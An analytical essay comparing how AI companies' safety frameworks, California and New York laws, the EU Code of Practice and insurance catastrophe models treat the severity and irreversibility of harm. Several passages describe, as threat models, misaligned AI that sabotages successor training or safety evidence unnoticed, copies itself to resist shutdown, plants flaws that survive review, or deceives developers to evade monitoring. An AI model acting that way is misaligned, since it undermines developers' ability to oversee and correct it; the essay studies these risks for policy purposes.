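The OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google frameworks all have wording about whether harm can be stopped or repaired, but none uses it to grade harm. OpenAI and Meta use it to decide which risks to cover, Anthropic uses it to define a capability threshold, and Google uses it to decide how well developers should guard a model against theft. A company could also use it to distinguish extinction from a brief scare that people recover from, without measuring the size of either harm.

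### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

The last of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking an area of ability is that the risk must be "instantaneous or irremediable". This means that people feel the severe harms as soon as the outcome happens, or that the harms are bound to follow because no feasible measure could prevent or repair them after the event. For example, the outcome might be the release of a virus, and the harms would be the resulting deaths.

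Because of the "or", a risk needs to meet only one of the two conditions. The examples below are all large enough to count as severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

| Example | Speed | Can anyone head off or repair the harm? | Meets the criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack blacks out half a continent for two weeks and costs $300 billion, and engineers then restore the grid | Fast | Yes | Yes |
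| A nerve agent kills 3,000 people in an afternoon | Fast | No | Yes |
| A virus kills ten million people over three years, and no vaccine or treatment works | Slow | No | Yes |
| Automated fraud takes $300 billion from savers over ten years, and governments gradually stop it and repay them | Slow | Yes | No |

OpenAI's criterion excludes only harm that is both slow and reparable. The blackout qualifies because it is sudden, even though the power comes back. The nerve agent counts no more for being both sudden and irreparable. OpenAI applies the criterion when it chooses what to track, but neither condition appears in its general definitions of the High and Critical thresholds.

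Asking whether a harm is immediate or irremediable is a good way to test whether a company can safely wait to prepare for it, though it would be a strange test of permanence. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the current version, presents the five criteria as reasons to make it a priority "to prepare in advance". A company can watch for a slow, reparable harm and correct its mistakes, but it has no time to respond to an immediate harm and no way to repair an irremediable one. Either property is a reason to prepare early, so OpenAI doesn't need to distinguish fast harms from lasting ones for this purpose.

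Summaries can easily drop the "or". The Decoder's news report *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the framework's focus as "severe, novel, and irreversible harm", although it also lists the criterion as "immediate or irreversible". A reader who saw only the first phrase would think that OpenAI had excluded harms that are immediate but reversible, such as the blackout.

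An irremediable risk enters the framework only if it also meets the other four criteria. If a society handed its institutions to AI systems over twenty years and could never take them back, the harm would meet the fifth criterion, irremediability. It would fail the severity criterion, however, because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A model that can copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources might be very hard to get rid of, but OpenAI lists this ability under "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track, because it considers its account of the threat too immature. Nuclear weapons are also a research category, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information.

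### Meta's original

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria. Meta (2025) had published its four criteria in February, two months before OpenAI's update. They required a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI copied the definition of "instantaneous or irremediable" almost word for word, replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", and added a requirement that the risk be measurable.

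That replacement removed a second reference to irreversibility. Meta's definition of a catastrophic outcome includes "potentially irreversible" effects. If this is a strict requirement, a risk like the blackout meets Meta's last criterion but fails this earlier one, because engineers can reverse the damage. But "potentially" is a weak word, and Meta doesn't seem to apply the requirement strictly.

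Meta kept both clauses unchanged in its 2026 version, where it also explains that some catastrophic harms may not meet all four criteria because, for example, they "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". Meta handles those harms through other safety processes.

This explanation doesn't match the criterion. A harm fails "instantaneous or irremediable" only if it is both gradual and remediable, but Meta's explanation suggests that either property could be enough to exclude it. The difference matters most for slow harms that nobody can repair, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. The criterion includes these harms, but the explanation might exclude them.

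One of Meta's catastrophic outcomes is hard to fit with either reading. It covers large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams", including schemes that win a victim's trust over time. Such losses build up over weeks or months, and banks and courts can sometimes recover part of the money. Meta may regard the total as irremediable because the losses would grow faster than anyone could repay them, but it doesn't give its reasoning.

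Meta defines loss of control more strictly than OpenAI does. It limits the term to cases where people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off AI systems with significant real-world effects, and "cannot feasibly regain" that ability. The definition in OpenAI's governance framework doesn't include that last condition. Read literally, Meta's definition excludes an accident that engineers soon contain. But the two outcomes Meta's thresholds test for, failure of evaluation and failure of monitoring, don't have to be permanent.

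### Self-improvement, the "potentially irremediable" risk

AI self-improvement is the only tracked area for which OpenAI states which half of the fifth criterion is met, calling it a "potentially irremediable risk". The danger is that AI abilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track, so the company's oversight methods might no longer work by the time anyone knew they were needed.

OpenAI does not require stronger safeguards for self-improvement than for its other two areas, though any extra requirements for irremediable harm should appear there. At the High level, it requires only security controls for the model. For biology and chemistry it also requires safeguards against misuse, and for cybersecurity it requires safeguards against both misuse and misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. For all three areas, the instruction at Critical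 is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI regards the High level for self-improvement as an early milestone, so the short list doesn't mean that it takes self-improvement less seriously. The word "irremediable" helps explain why OpenAI tracks self-improvement, but it has no visible effect on what the company must do about it.

### The dispute over persuasion

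OpenAI used these criteria to justify its decision to stop tracking persuasion. It wrote in 2025 that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-made content. It also said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

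In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change for *Fortune* under the headline claim that the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI claimed only that the risk falls outside the framework, and such a risk can still be serious. But the framework no longer sets any level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model.

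Whether persuasion meets the fifth criterion depends on how far the manipulation goes. If a foreign government uses a model to swing an election, the harm develops over months or years, and voters who regret the result can repair it by choosing someone else next time. But if the winner then abolishes elections and takes over the courts and the press, voters can no longer repair the harm. Unlike most other threats, manipulation can damage the institutions that a society uses to correct its mistakes.

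Even the second version would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm unless it also caused mass casualties or enormous economic damage. OpenAI's conclusion follows fairly directly from that definition, so a critic would have a stronger case against the definition than against how OpenAI applied it. OpenAI did not name the criterion, which makes the definition harder to challenge.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026, in its governance framework. The category includes election interference and attempts to "undermine democratic processes", but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three areas, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring is a sensible way to deal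 with slow harm that people can repair, but it gives much less protection if the harm is irreparable by the time anyone detects it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said that the *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves persuasion out, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Sabotage that nobody notices

Anthropic uses irreversibility to define its threshold for misaligned AI systems. A system reaches the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is good enough at acting alone and concealing what it does. Together these must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that "irreversibly and substantially" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now Anthropic is mainly thinking of systems used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with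 the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe.

In Anthropic's threshold, "irreversibly" describes the change in the odds of a catastrophe rather than the harm itself. Suppose an act of sabotage raises the chance of a global catastrophe this century from 2 per cent to 6 per cent but kills nobody immediately. A scale based on deaths would score it zero. Yet if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people, the extra four percentage points amount to about 33 million expected deaths. Anthropic's threshold covers the sabotage while staff may still be able to respond. The threshold is imprecise, though, because Anthropic gives no figure for "substantially", so a rise of half a percentage point might or might not count.

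The odds of an existential catastrophe also have to stay high. In the earlier example, a war doubled the yearly chance of such a catastrophe, but most of the added risk over a century disappeared if governments repaired the damage after ten years. A company that finds and removes a hidden flaw in its models reduces the added risk in the same way.

This probably explains why Anthropic equates irreversible sabotage with unnoticed sabotage. In its industry-wide recommendations, it suggests that developers show that their models cannot carry out "irreversible (which would generally mean unnoticed) sabotage". Anthropic doesn't spell out the reasoning, but AI developers normally keep earlier versions of their models and data. If staff discover that a model has planted a flaw in its successor's training data, they can discard the successor and train it again from a clean copy. That may take months,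 but it returns the odds to roughly where they were. If nobody notices, the flawed successor may help to build the next model and can pass the flaw on to it.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. A model might copy itself to computers all over the world, and the company might notice within minutes but never manage to delete every copy. Routine retraining can also remove a flaw that nobody knew about. Equating concealment with permanence is still a useful rule of thumb, because developers can test concealment but can't observe permanence. They can instruct a model to hide flaws in computer code and count how many get past the reviewers. OpenAI gives a similar ability, inserting hidden flaws that "survive expert review", as an example of its second tier for loss of control, but it doesn't connect this with whether anyone could undo the damage.

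Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of its own models published in August, separates the two kinds of threat more explicitly. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is likely to be mitigated, and makes separate claims for "reversible threats" and "irreversible threats" from models used inside the company. The separation makes sense because detecting damage the next morning may be enough if staff can repair it, but irreversible damage requires a safeguard that works before the model acts. Anthropic reaches the same verdict on both claims, so it uses the distinction to organise its argument, not to grade irreversible threats as more severe.

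### How well to guard a model

Google considers recovery when recommending how well developers should protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model freely. Google takes its security levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers.

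For cyberattacks, Google recommends a security level it calls 2+, which may include background checks and a team that looks for threats from insiders. It thinks stricter security would probably not justify the harm to innovation, because it expects automated defences and "social adaptation" to limit the damage after a theft, though it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a model useful for cyberattacks. It recommends the same level for manipulation, where it expects harm to develop more slowly and thinks social defences could work.

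Google recommends a stricter level, level 3, for models that have substantially accelerated AI research. The theft of such a model could affect society's ability to adapt to powerful AI and govern it, and Google warns that these effects "may have long-lasting consequences". Level 3 may add measures that stop anyone from getting access alone. Google recommends level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research, because it fears that nobody could defend against what a thief might build.

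Of the four companies, Google most clearly connects the strength of a safeguard to recovery, but other considerations can outweigh recovery. Google says that defences against certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build, which on its own would call for stricter security than manipulation does. But it recommends level 2+ for both, because the people whom a weapons model would help most have low to medium resources, and Google doubts that they could steal from a well-defended company. It also doesn't go above level 3 for accelerated research, partly because stolen weights would be of limited use without the systems and workflows around them.

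Google and OpenAI both expect much of the defence against manipulation to come from society. OpenAI cites this as one reason for handling persuasion outside its main framework, whereas Google keeps manipulation in its framework and recommends moderate security. A Google model that reaches the manipulation threshold therefore needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before general release. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

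Google applies its reasoning about recovery only to theft. When it decides whether to release a model, it considers how well the safeguards work, how likely misuse is and what the consequences would be, how widely it will release the model, and what other available models can do. Lasting harm could count as one of the consequences, but Google does not list it as a separate factor.

### Which kind of irreversibility each clause covers

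The companies' clauses cover all three senses of irreversibility: a permanent loss, a process that nobody can stop, and a lasting increase in the odds of a later catastrophe. The clauses match these senses only approximately, especially where they use "irremediable", which can mean that nobody can prevent the harm or that nobody can repair it.

| Clause | What the company uses it for | Closest sense of irreversibility |
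|---|---|---|
| "Instantaneous or irremediable" (OpenAI and Meta) | Admitting a risk | A process that nobody can stop; "instantaneous" concerns only speed |
| "Potentially irreversible" effects (Meta) | Admitting a risk | Permanent loss |
| Control that people "cannot feasibly regain" (Meta) | Defining loss of control | Permanent loss |
| Sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of catastrophe (Anthropic) | Defining a capability threshold | Lasting rise in the odds |
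| Defences and social adaptation (Google) | Justifying lighter security | A process that people can stop |
| "Long-lasting consequences" for governing AI (Google) | Justifying stricter security | Lasting rise in the odds |

None of the four frameworks has a separate grade for irreversible harm, meaning harm that no later effort could repair. The companies also don't say how long a loss must last to count as irreversible, or what people would need to keep in order to recover. None of the frameworks has a general rule requiring stronger safeguards for a risk of irreversible harm than for a risk of equally large harm that people could repair.

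Under OpenAI's framework, a model that can fully automate AI research is at Critical for self-improvement, and the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If such a model escaped OpenAI's control, staff might shut it down after a month and $300 billion of damage, or nobody might ever regain control. OpenAI doesn't say whether safeguards that are adequate against the first outcome must also be adequate against the second.

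## What severity tests do AI laws and codes set?

A legislature could settle the question OpenAI leaves open by requiring stronger safeguards for possible harms that are larger or harder to undo. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. The two state laws set a single low severity floor and require almost nothing extra above it. The European rules mention reversibility several times and require companies to estimate how severe a harm would be, but they let companies decide how to respond to a high estimate.

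### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, gives the full text. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A fall in share prices doesn't count as a loss of property.

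The single-incident condition could exclude some very large harms. If a model stole $300 billion over ten years through millions of small frauds, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or millions. A gradual but permanent handover of power to AI systems would probably fall outside the definition, because no single incident would cause it and losing self-government is neither an injury nor damage to property.

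Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The table compares both versions with SB 53, using the original text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and the Senate's amending bill (2026).

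| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as signed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
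| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Replaced | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by aligning the law with California's. New York adopted California's definition almost word for word, which probably explains why the floor fell from 100 people to just over 50.

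Congress has not changed either floor. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a single federal statute could remove it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought that November's midterm elections would not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard.

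### Why the state floors are low

A floor of 50 people makes sense for the duties these laws impose. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. These duties cost such companies little, so applying them too widely does little harm. California's legislature wanted timely reports so the government could monitor and respond to new dangers. If the floor were thousands of deaths, officials might receive no reports until a disaster had happened.

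Some reporting duties apply when far fewer than 50 people are harmed. In both states, a developer must report a loss of control over a frontier model that injures one person. Even if nobody is hurt, the developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Light duties don't fully explain the low floors, because New York's first version combined a floor of 100 people with a ban on releasing a model. The ban applied only if the risk was "unreasonable", so it didn't cover every model that could conceivably hurt 100 people. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing the probability and size of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Suppose two models each have a one-in-100,000 chance of enabling an attack. If the attack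 would kill 100 people, the expected toll is 0.001 deaths, and the benefits of releasing the model could easily outweigh it. If it would kill 100 million, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A court could therefore have allowed the first release and forbidden the second without another threshold.

New York therefore removed the duty most likely to become stricter as severity increased. The Senate draft's duty of care might also become stricter with severity, depending on how Congress writes it and how courts apply it.

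The remaining duties hardly grow as harm becomes more severe. Penalties in both states depend on the severity of the violation, which is not the same as the severity of the harm, and they have a fixed maximum. In California, the maximum for failing to report an incident is $1 million, whether it has 60 victims or 60 million. Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and this deadline is the same for one person as for a whole country. New York's new oversight office may consider an incident's severity when deciding whether to pass a report to other agencies, but this gives the developer no further duty.

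Both legislatures wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this appears in their opening statements of findings and intent, which impose no separate duty. Both laws also say that a company's framework may include thresholds with several tiers. A company could therefore set a stricter tier for unrecoverable harms, but neither state requires one.

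Damages in ordinary lawsuits can grow with the harm, and both laws leave existing legal duties in place. But a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. At $10 million a death, damages for ten million deaths would come to $100 trillion, far more than any company is worth.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied duties to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the strictest ones cover models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this risk without setting a minimum number of deaths or loss in euros. Under the definition, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* quotes, a systemic risk is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of businesses that use them. The impact may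 come from a model's reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

This definition is broader than the American ones. A permanent loss of self-government could count even if nobody died, and the Code's examples include risks to democratic processes and from the concentration of power. But the definition gives no figure for "significant", and it treats a serious but temporary harm the same as a permanent one.

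The Act itself refers to reversibility in two rules about AI systems, meaning products built with models. Its definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Article 7 lists the factors the Commission must consider before it adds new uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. One factor is how easily people could correct or reverse an outcome, but the same clause says that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. The factor can therefore help to separate risks to people from, say, a billing error, but it can't rank the risks to people, because it treats a broken arm and the collapse of civilisation alike.

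### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to help show that they comply with the Act, but doing so isn't conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies the infrastructure test to general-purpose models. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure after learning that its model was involved. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

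These deadlines give irreversibility more weight than the death toll, since a company has ten days to report whether its model caused one death or 10,000. But "irreversible" is hard to apply. On a strict reading, a cyberattack that caused a two-week blackout would not be irreversible, so the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach would apply. The company would also have to judge within two days whether the damage was permanent, probably before anyone knew, though a cautious company would report early anyway.

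Appendix 1.2 of the European Commission's Code lists "Difficult or impossible to reverse" among the contributing characteristics of systemic risk. This covers lasting changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort, resources or time to repair. The list also includes, as separate characteristics, the speed of a risk and its ability to set off further risks. OpenAI and Meta instead combine speed and irreparability in a single test, "instantaneous or irremediable". The Code does not distinguish damage that takes 30 years to repair from permanent damage.

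When companies decide whether a risk counts as systemic, they consider how difficult it is to reverse, alongside three essential characteristics taken from the Act's definition. They must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Difficulty of reversal can therefore help bring another risk within the Code, but it can't affect whether these four are included. The appendix also doesn't require stronger safeguards for risks that are difficult to reverse.

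Severity matters more at the next stage, where Measure 3.4 requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm from each systemic risk. They may use numbers, such as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or words such as "moderate" and "critical". A company that chose words could rate both an attack that kills 5,000 people and human extinction as "critical". Its top grade would then have no upper limit, and the estimate would still satisfy the required format.

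Measure 4.1 then requires companies to set risk tiers and explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though companies may also include risk estimates. The Code therefore allows companies to consider severity when setting tiers but doesn't require it, and its basic approach matches the companies' own. If a risk is unacceptable, the company may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

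Measure 4.1 works against open top grades because it requires a company to define, for each risk, at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for cyber offence, and the third closely matches the Critical threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. GPT-6 Astra reached that threshold in September 2026, so OpenAI would seem to need a fourth tier. The public document only summarises the framework OpenAI uses for the EU, and the full version may already contain it. A fourth tier could still rank only ability, but OpenAI would have to describe a model more dangerous than Astra.

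The measure also requires tiers for all four mandatory risks. OpenAI's public document has none for harmful manipulation, although the full version may differ here too.

The best case for a legal duty that grows with severity rests on the Code's more general wording. Scrutiny must be "proportionate to the systemic risks", and each safety margin, the allowance for error in judging a risk, must be appropriate to the risk. The resources a company devotes to a serious incident must match its severity. If two risks were equally likely but one would kill a thousand times as many people, a company that treated them identically would have trouble defending itself. But the Code does not say how much more the larger risk requires, so a regulator who could object to identical treatment would have no figure for judging whether slightly stricter treatment of the larger risk was enough.

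### "Intolerable" risk in the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to give examples of such situations. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

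"Intolerable" describes the risk that remains after safeguards, not a size of harm above "severe". An attack that would kill 3,000 people could therefore be an intolerable risk while a much less likely extinction was a tolerable one. The commitments don't define either word with a number. A company could set a much lower acceptable probability for outcomes with no recovery, or use the same limit for every severe harm. The commitments are voluntary, so no court or regulator can enforce them directly.

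### Two floors in one company

OpenAI now has two severity floors. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, covers risks of "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. Its *Preparedness Framework* starts at harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the second floor is about 40 times the first in number of people, and it is at least 200 times the first in dollars. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* reflects its own evolving practices and may define catastrophic risk differently from the law.

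OpenAI's lower floor doesn't quite match SB 53 either. The law's threshold can be met by 51 serious injuries, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. This may not matter in practice, because OpenAI introduces the figures with the word "including" and also refers to the law's definition.

Anthropic separates the two purposes more completely. It addresses SB 53 in its *Frontier Compliance Framework*, first published in December 2025, and uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A risk of 60 deaths can therefore be catastrophic under SB 53 but fall far short of the examples in the policy.

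Two floors are reasonable if the lower one triggers reports and the higher one triggers expensive safeguards. OpenAI's governance framework starts at 50 deaths and its *Preparedness Framework* at thousands, but the governance framework's top tiers for cyber offence and biological weapons describe nearly the same abilities as the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical thresholds. If OpenAI can lower its floor fortyfold and keep nearly the same tests, the floor has little influence on which models reach the top tier.

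OpenAI still considers "the scale and probability of harm" later, when it assesses residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. It will not deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. It could apply a stricter limit to an engineered pandemic than to an attack that kills 60 people, but it gives no limit for either.

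## Where do insurance catastrophe models stop?

Insurers measure disasters in dollars and estimate the yearly chance of each size of loss. A company that insures half the buildings in a city has to work out how much money it would need after an earthquake, and a grade such as "critical", as used in AI companies' frameworks, doesn't help with that. The insurers' scale has no upper limit in principle, but commercial cover runs out at about a tenth of the financial harm at which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* begins.

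### From simulated events to a curve

A catastrophe model starts with a large set of simulated events, often tens of thousands of storms or earthquakes, each with a yearly probability. For each event, the model estimates the damage to a list of insured buildings, based on where they stand and how strong they are. For a pandemic, the list contains people sorted by age and health, and the model estimates a death rate. Finally, the model applies the financial terms of the policies, mainly the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears) and the limit (the most that the insurer will pay).

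The table shows a made-up model with only three earthquakes. The insurer pays for damage above $0.5 billion, up to a limit of $10 billion.

| Earthquake | Yearly chance | Damage | Insurer pays | Yearly chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 2% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | 2.6% |
| Large | 0.5% | $8 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.6% |
| Very large | 0.1% | $30 billion | $10 billion | 0.1% |

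Plotting the last column against the damage gives an exceedance probability curve, which shows the yearly chance of a loss larger than any given size. (A similar plot for deaths is called an F-N curve.) The insurer can draw a second curve for its own payments, but that curve stops at its $10 billion limit. An earthquake that did $300 billion of damage would cost this insurer no more than the $30 billion one, so a scale based on its payments would put both in the same open-ended top grade.

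Insurers use several measures taken from the curve:

- The return period of a loss is one divided by its yearly chance. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5 per cent chance each year, and a 39 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century.
- Probable maximum loss is the loss at a return period that the insurer chooses, often 100 or 250 years. Despite the name, larger losses are possible.
- Value at risk is the same kind of figure with a percentage attached. At 99.5 per cent, it is the loss that the insurer has a 0.5 per cent chance of exceeding in a year.
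- Tail value at risk is the average of all the losses beyond that point.

Only tail value at risk depends on how bad the worst losses are.

### The 1-in-200-year standard

Solvency II, the EU's capital standard for insurers, uses value at risk. It requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss over one year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as typical of such rules. Switzerland instead uses tail value at risk at 99 per cent.

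The EU's standard formula sets a fixed stress for catastrophic mortality. Under a 2015 regulation, a life insurer must be able to withstand a sudden rise of 0.15 percentage points in death rates over the next 12 months, or 1.5 extra deaths for every 1,000 people insured. The same rise across all 8.3 billion people alive would mean about 12.5 million extra deaths. WHO's estimate for 2021, the worst year of COVID-19, was 10.4 million excess deaths, or about 1.3 per 1,000, so the EU's stress is slightly more severe. The comparison is rough because insured people tend to be healthier than the population as a whole.

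Pandemic modellers have produced figures of the same order. Madhav and colleagues, in *Pandemics: Risks, Impacts, and Mitigation* (2017), used an exceedance probability curve to estimate a 1 per cent yearly chance of an influenza pandemic that kills nearly six million people or more. Six million deaths would have been about 0.8 per 1,000 of the world's population at the time. The return period is 100 years, half as long as the EU's.

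The Forecasting Research Institute uses the death of a tenth of humanity within five years as its threshold for a catastrophe, which is far outside this range. Spread evenly, that would mean 20 deaths per 1,000 people each year for five years, with each year at 13 times the EU's stress.

Stopping at 1 in 200 suits the regulator's aim of keeping insurers able to pay their customers in almost every year, which doesn't require knowing much about the remaining 0.5 per cent of years. Estimates of very rare losses are also unreliable, so insurers would have many grounds to dispute a capital requirement that depended on them. But an insurer can therefore meet the standard without working out whether its 1-in-10,000-year loss is twice its 1-in-200-year loss or a thousand times as large.

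### What a limit leaves out

Suppose the yearly chance of a loss above *x* billion dollars is 0.5/*x*, for *x* from 100 to 100,000. The chance of losing more than $100 billion is then 1 in 200, and the chance of losing more than $1 trillion is 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that no loss can exceed $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy.

A layer is a band of losses between two amounts. The expected yearly loss in a layer is the area under the curve between those amounts, which here is 0.5 × ln(upper amount ÷ lower amount). This is 0.5 × ln 2, or $0.35 billion, for the layer from $100 billion to $200 billion, and 0.5 × ln 500, or $3.11 billion, for the layer from $200 billion to $100 trillion.

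| Layer | Expected yearly loss | Share of the tail |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $200 billion | $0.35 billion | 10% |
| $200 billion to $1 trillion | $0.80 billion | 23% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $1.15 billion | 33% |
| $10 trillion to $100 trillion | $1.15 billion | 33% |

An insurer with a limit at $200 billion therefore leaves out about 90 per cent of the expected loss in this tail. Its value at risk at 99.5 per cent is $100 billion with or without the limit. The tail value at risk is about $791 billion for the whole curve, but $169 billion if the insurer counts nothing above its limit.

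The result also depends on the largest loss the curve includes. Every tenfold step in loss size adds the same $1.15 billion to the expected loss, because the losses get ten times larger and ten times rarer. If that maximum were $1,000 trillion instead of $100 trillion, the tail value at risk would rise to more than $1 trillion, but the value at risk wouldn't change.

I chose a fat-tailed curve, in which the chance of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. A steeper curve gives a milder result.

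If the yearly chance were 50/*x*² instead, it would still be 1 in 200 at $100 billion, but a limit at $200 billion would leave out only half of the expected loss. Modellers can use physics and long records to choose between such curves for storms and earthquakes. AI catastrophes have no such record, and a capital standard based on the 1-in-200-year loss would require the same capital under both curves.

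### Limits, exclusions and insolvency

Actual insurance limits are much lower than $200 billion. Trout (2025) found in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the largest property and liability policies are in the low billions of dollars, and that a company with several might have up to $20 billion of total cover. California's $1 billion floor for a catastrophic risk is well within that range, but OpenAI's floor of hundreds of billions is at least ten times the $20 billion maximum.

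Insurers also use the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events than AI companies do. Trout and colleagues apply it to losses starting at hundreds of millions of dollars. They call anything above $50 billion a "societal-scale risk" and consider it nearly impossible to insure in conventional private markets. This is another top grade with no upper limit, so it includes both a $60 billion infrastructure failure and the end of civilisation.

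Exclusions remove whole causes of loss from a policy. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Since 2023, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has also required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function, so cover for these attacks ends once the harm is severe enough.

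Exclusions for AI are newer. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses from ISO, which drafts policy wording for American insurers. Under the broadest, a general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, whatever the size of the loss. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

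For now, many policies neither include nor exclude AI accidents, so insurers may owe money for accidents they never priced. Trout and colleagues think most of the risk from AI agents is in such "silent" cover.

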